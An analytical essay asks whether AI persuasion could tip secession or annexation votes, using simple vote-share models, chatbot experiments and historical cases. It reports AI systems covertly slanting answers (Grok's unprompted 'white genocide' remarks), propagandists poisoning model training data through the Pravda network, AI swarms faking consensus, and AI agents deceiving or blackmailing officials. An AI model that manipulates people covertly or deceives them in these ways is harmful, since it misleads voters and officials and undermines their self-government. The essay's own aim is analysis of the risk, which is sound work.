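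Simon has taken AI persuasion more seriously since the large chatbot experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models have become very good at changing minds in conversation, but thinks it may be harder to turn that ability into real-world influence.

Another sceptical argument, made in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), is that if every campaign and intelligence agency already had a tool that outperformed the best human persuaders, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not. This counts strongly against effects of ten points, but much less against effects of one or two, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error.

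The two sides largely agree about how persuasive AI is now. Linch had already reached almost the same conclusion as Tadepalli in an October 2026 article. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the gap between AI's persuasiveness in experiments and in ordinary life will close.

### Three claims about territory

When applied to territory, warnings about AI persuasion could mean that AI will tip a close vote, build a majority for secession or annexation where none exists, or help a state take land without a vote. Each claim needs different evidence. Tipping a close vote takes a small shift at the right time, while building a majority takes a large, lasting one. Taking land without a vote may not require persuading any inhabitants.

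### How many votes a campaign could add

Let s be the share of voters who already favour the change, r the share the campaign reaches, and f the persuasion rate. The most a one-sided campaign can add is

r × f × (1 − s)

The table shows the share of voters a campaign would have to reach to bring support to 50 percent. With a persuasion rate of 10 percent, a campaign that starts from 47 percent support would have to reach about 57 percent of voters, while one that starts from 40 percent would fall short even if it reached every voter.

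| Support beforehand | Rate of 4% | Rate of 10% | Rate of 20% | Rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 47% | Impossible | 57% | 28% | 14% |
| 45% | Impossible | 91% | 45% | 23% |
| 40% | Impossible | Impossible | 83% | 42% |
| 25% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 83% |

Serbian radio in Croatia had a persuasion rate of 3 to 4 percent. Rates of 30 percent or more come from unusual cases, such as independent television's effect on the vote for a Russian party only a few months old. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income shifted a hypothetical ballot by 21 points, so its persuasion rate was at least 21 percent that day. If 40 percent of that effect lasted a month, the rate would fall to about 8 percent. At these rates, a separatist movement with 47 percent support could reach a majority if roughly a quarter of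 voters had such a conversation on the eve of the vote, or two thirds of them a month earlier.

These rates probably overstate how persuasive AI would be in a territorial vote, because many people have firmer views on their country than most Americans have on basic income. Even so, the calculation makes it plausible that AI could change the result of a vote as close as Quebec's in 1995.

Building a majority is harder. A movement with 25 percent support, about what the separatist option won in Alberta, would reach only 40 percent at a persuasion rate of 20 percent, even if every voter heard only its side. To win a majority, it would need a rate above 33 percent, and the effect would have to last until the vote. The chatbot experiments provide no evidence of such a rate on a question of nationality.

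#### Adding the other side

Few campaigns run unopposed. If a campaign converts a share a of opponents while its rival converts a share b of supporters, support ends at

s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a

If each side converts 10 percent of the other's supporters, a movement that starts with 40 percent support rises only to 42 percent, and one that starts with 47 percent rises to 47.6. Equally effective campaigns move the result towards a tie but cannot give the smaller side a majority. Even a movement that starts at 47 percent and converts 10 percent of its opponents loses if the other side converts about 5 percent of the movement's supporters. Giving both sides the same AI tools would therefore do little for the side that starts behind, unless it used them better or reached more people.

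The calculation leaves out turnout. If 40 percent of the population favours secession and four fifths of them vote, secession wins if no more than half of its opponents vote. AI may be better at influencing turnout than at changing opinions, as the petition experiments suggested. But the home state can more easily dismiss a victory that depends on opponents not voting, as Madrid did in Catalonia in 2017.

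### From a majority to a new border

After winning a vote, an independence movement still has to gain control of the land and then recognition. Suppose an AI campaign raises the chance of winning an independence vote from 30 to 60 percent. If the home state has a 90 percent chance of honouring a Yes vote, the chance of a new state rises from 27 to 54 percent. If the home state has only a 5 percent chance of honouring it, the chance of a new state rises from 1.5 to 3 percent. The campaign is equally persuasive in both cases, but it adds 27 percentage points in the first and only 1.5 in the second.

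A campaign could instead try to persuade the home state's voters to let the territory go, or foreign voters to demand recognition. Biafra's supporters tried the second approach in 1968 and had considerable success with Western audiences, but only five governments recognised Biafra. AI might produce more sympathy at lower cost, but it would not reduce a government's fear of encouraging its own separatists or its interest in a neighbour's oil.

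The claim that AI could change the outcome of a vote therefore applies mainly to territories whose government has promised to respect the result, and there are few of these at any time. Cheap AI would let more campaigns try to influence votes, but it would not increase the number of binding votes.

### Would cheap messages change the result?

AI may remove the limits that held earlier campaigns back, which would make their record a poor guide. The most obvious limit is cost. In Upper Silesia, the main German league had at least 10,000 agents for about 1.2 million voters, or roughly one for every 120. Software could give every voter a canvasser for very little money. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns have begun trying something like this, using AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to try to persuade them.

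Low cost helps poor campaigners most, such as a small separatist party or a foreign sponsor with many possible targets, but it does not give voters more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and competition for attention should increase as messages become cheaper. Velez and colleagues paid people to talk to a chatbot, yet its hidden argument came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. They estimate that reaching 60 percent of users would have taken 11 more weeks without extra features to prompt economic topics.

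### A conversation for every voter

A radio station broadcasts the same programme to people who agree with it and people who are offended by it, which is how Serbian radio strengthened Croatian nationalists. A chatbot can give each person different arguments. If that prevented backlash, campaigns could work in places where broadcasts fail. For example, the hypothetical separatist channel lost about one percentage point of total support where only 15 percent of people sympathised. Without the backlash, it would have gained 1.5 points there.

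The evidence for this advantage is good within its limits. Chatbots moved people who disagreed, and beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly by supplying more information. In an earlier version of that work, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, so the advantage seems to come from answering questions well rather than from psychological profiling.

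People may also resist persuasion less when it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked with the same AI model, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a program. This weakens Simon's prediction that people will discount chatbots as they discount politicians. But the topics were harmless, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and voters may argue harder if they believe a rival government is behind the chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite research in which models were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased.

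Opponents of secession can also use chatbots to talk to voters, and in a referendum they usually have a strong position to defend. Questions about pensions, currency and passports can be answered with facts, many of which would favour staying. A well-informed chatbot might make some voters more cautious about secession, even if a pro-secession campaign had paid for it.

### Invented majorities

The most distinctive ability that Schroeder and colleagues attribute to AI swarms is faking agreement. Many people speak up only after others have, so a single invented voice could lead a whole group to speak up. Earlier campaigners had to fill squares with real people to get this effect, and the Deutsche Front in the Saar also used threats.

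That mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that fake accounts have triggered it in a sovereignty dispute. Alberta's separatists lost heavily despite dominating the debate online, but most of their accounts were presumably genuine, so the result does not directly test the effect of a swarm. People also check what they see online against neighbours, colleagues and polls. Someone who answers a false call to protest will find that nobody else came. Invented majorities would be more dangerous where people are afraid to talk to one another and so have fewer ways to check.

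Schroeder and colleagues argue that well-meaning AI swarms could not simply cancel out malicious ones, because outrage spreads better than civility and honest campaigners will not impersonate people. The imbalance is real, but in a territorial dispute the home state has other advantages, such as the police raids and website blocks that Moldova used in 2025. Governments can misuse these powers, and people who see their own government do so may have another reason to leave the state.

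Exposing a swarm would not necessarily defeat it either. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may welcome exposure, because people who learn that much online talk is artificial can stop trusting any of it. Simon has a similar worry about trust. Distrust could make a disputed plebiscite harder to settle, but it is not the same as loyalty to another state.

### Assistants under someone else's control

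Audiences have usually chosen their own propaganda, which is one reason it so often reached people who already agreed. An AI assistant could also reach people who disagree, because people of every opinion ask it questions. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and 42 percent of those users searched for information with them. It also reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. A foreign assistant can reach a whole country, whereas in 2014 hills and transmitter range determined which Ukrainian villages received Russian channels.

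Slanting an assistant is clearly possible. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Outsiders might also influence an assistant. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which propagandists fill the web with text so that AI models learn from it. They cite the Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently for web crawlers to collect. The duplication is good evidence of the network's purpose, but weaker evidence that the network changes what chatbots tell people about borders.

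The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of the effect. Their hidden persuasion shifted the imaginary ballot by one point, and about half of the group encountered the argument because of it, so its persuasion rate was only about 2 percent, and possibly zero. A company that argued more openly would shift opinion more, but its users would notice. The open conversation had about ten times the hidden version's effect on opinion, and about twelve times its effect on users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

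That trade-off protects people who can switch to another assistant, so it would offer much less protection if a government required one assistant and blocked the others. Such a government would normally control television and schools too, so it is hard to say what AI would add. It would most likely use the assistant to hold territory it had already taken, by giving the inhabitants its own account of every subject they ask about. A government could also block a neighbour's assistant, as Kyiv ordered cable companies to drop Russian channels in 2014, provided it acted before a crisis and its citizens accepted losing access.

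### Officials and soldiers

To help a state seize land, an information campaign may need to influence only a few hundred people in the defending government, its military command and the officials who advise them. In 2014, Russian denials left the Ukrainian government unsure how to respond, and Ukrainian soldiers in Crimea stayed in their bases. Broadcasts were poorly suited to reaching such people, but AI software could write to each of them, imitate a colleague's voice and keep up a friendship for months.

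Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI for this kind of deception, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI agents could research their targets, send gifts or attempt blackmail. This threat is the strongest reason to think the past may be a poor guide, because only a few people must be fooled, and only until the land has changed hands. It also relies on deception more than persuasion, so we can learn little about it from the small effects of mass campaigns on voters.

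Nobody appears to have documented a seizure of territory that depended on AI deception, and an attacker would still need soldiers close enough to take the ground. Armies can check messages through codes, separate channels and officers who know one another, and officials can use AI to spot forgeries. Moscow confused Kyiv without AI, so the gain from AI would be only its improvement over older methods of deception.

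That difference could still matter. Land grabs since 1945 have happened a little less than once a year, and attackers have kept the land in about half of them. If better deception raised that share to 60 percent, there would be roughly one more successful seizure every ten or twelve years, plus any that attackers would not otherwise have tried. Altman found that attackers increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison. Attackers there have fewer officials to deceive and less need to deceive them.

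### Slow and hidden effects

Another reason to distrust the record is that most studies measure effects over days or months, and the best covert campaigns may leave nothing to measure. Suppose a foreign state shifted national identity by 0.3 points a year. Ordinary polls would not detect the change for a decade, but it would reach nine points after thirty years. Schroeder and colleagues describe a similar process, in which AI swarms stay in a community for years.

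Whether small pushes build up depends on how much of each one survives. If a campaign adds g points every year and a share d of the accumulated gain lasts until the next, the total can never exceed

g / (1 − d)

In the longest follow-up of the chatbot experiments, about 14 percent of the effect remained after up to ten months. If the same share remained after a year, a campaign that added one point every year would never be more than 1.2 points ahead. If 90 percent remained, its lead could approach ten points. Durability therefore matters more than the size of any single push. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues was too short to rule out a build-up over years. The large, lasting changes in national identity came where a government ran the schools or where people had built a political life of their own, neither of which a foreign chatbot provides.

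The historical record also overstates the influence of some campaigns. Contemporaries gave Hearst and Hitler's speeches more credit than later research supports, and firms like Cambridge Analytica had a commercial reason to exaggerate their power. If a hidden campaign had moved a border, there would also be a territorial change that armies, diplomats and existing loyalties could not explain. The largest gaps in the evidence are the summer and autumn of 1934 in the Saar, and the days in February 2014 between the fall of Yanukovych and the arrival of Russian soldiers at the Crimean parliament. Propaganda may have changed many minds in both. But most Saarlanders again chose the option that led to joining Germany in 1955, when the Nazis were gone, and Russian soldiers seized the Crimean parliament before the inhabitants had voted on joining Russia.
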